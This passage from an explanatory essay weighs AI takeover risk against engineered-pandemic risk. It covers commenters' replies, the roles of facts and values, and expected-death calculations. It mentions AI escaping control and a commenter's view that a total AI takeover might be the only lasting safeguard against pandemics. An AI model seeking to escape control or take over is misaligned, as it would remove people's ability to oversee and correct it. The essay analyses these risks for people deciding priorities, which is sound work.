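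One commenter replied to Dickens that developers could direct AI towards monitoring biological hazards. The commenter agrees that a total takeover may be the only lasting solution, but thinks monitoring could give people much more time. Monitoring could also become oppressive, so the commenter suggests systems that can only look for biological threats, with limits that outsiders can verify. Governments and companies would still have to choose such protective uses and pay for them.

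Another commenter disputes Dickens's assumption that nobody can yet make a pathogen capable of ending humanity, guessing that some states already could but have had no reason to. The commenter bases this guess on published gain-of-function research, without naming a particular study. If it is right, AI would matter less for adding new knowledge than for helping terrorists who do have a reason. Slowing science would then leave much of the danger in place, and safeguards on materials and models would be more valuable than Dickens suggests.

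Dickens's comparison also leaves out futures in which AI stops improving. He says biological risk in 2036 would be lower then, and takeover risk would presumably be lower too. The trade-off applies only if AI keeps advancing until it is powerful enough to take control. This trade-off is a good objection to building superintelligence quickly as a defence against disease, but it doesn't mean that every step to reduce one risk increases the other.

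### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as when AI will be able to escape control, whether a recipe for ruin exists, and how much alignment research speeds up AI. Better evidence could settle them, but perhaps not soon. Nielsen compares the debate to the one about climate change in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. He adds that superintelligence may be harder to model than the climate, because people can't predict the actions of something much cleverer than they are.

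People can also agree on every fact and still rank the risks differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an epidemic that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, and a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone. The epidemic causes 40 million expected deaths and the AI disaster 8 million, so someone who counts only people alive today would put the epidemic first. Someone who also counts 100 future people for each person alive, and thinks the survivors of an epidemic would eventually rebuild the population, would put AI first. The expected loss from AI would then be 808 million lives, about 20 times the loss from the epidemic.

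Values matter less when the probabilities of the two risks are far apart. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected deaths among people alive today exceed 800 million. Even someone who gave no weight to future generations would put AI first in this example. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI and biological risks could both remain top priorities for people who care only about humans alive today, provided transformative AI arrives as soon as 2030. If it doesn't arrive that soon, the case depends more on concern for future generations.

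Which risk to put first also depends on how much uncertainty a person will accept. 80,000 Hours will support work that may achieve nothing if the possible benefit is large enough, but acknowledges that others prefer problems where they can be more confident of doing good. People with that preference have reason to favour work on vaccines and clean air over research on controlling a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

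People also have to weigh bad outcomes other than extinction. An AI takeover might leave most people alive but powerless, and a government might prevent epidemics by constantly watching everyone. Forecasters can estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they can't calculate how many lives a loss of freedom is worth.
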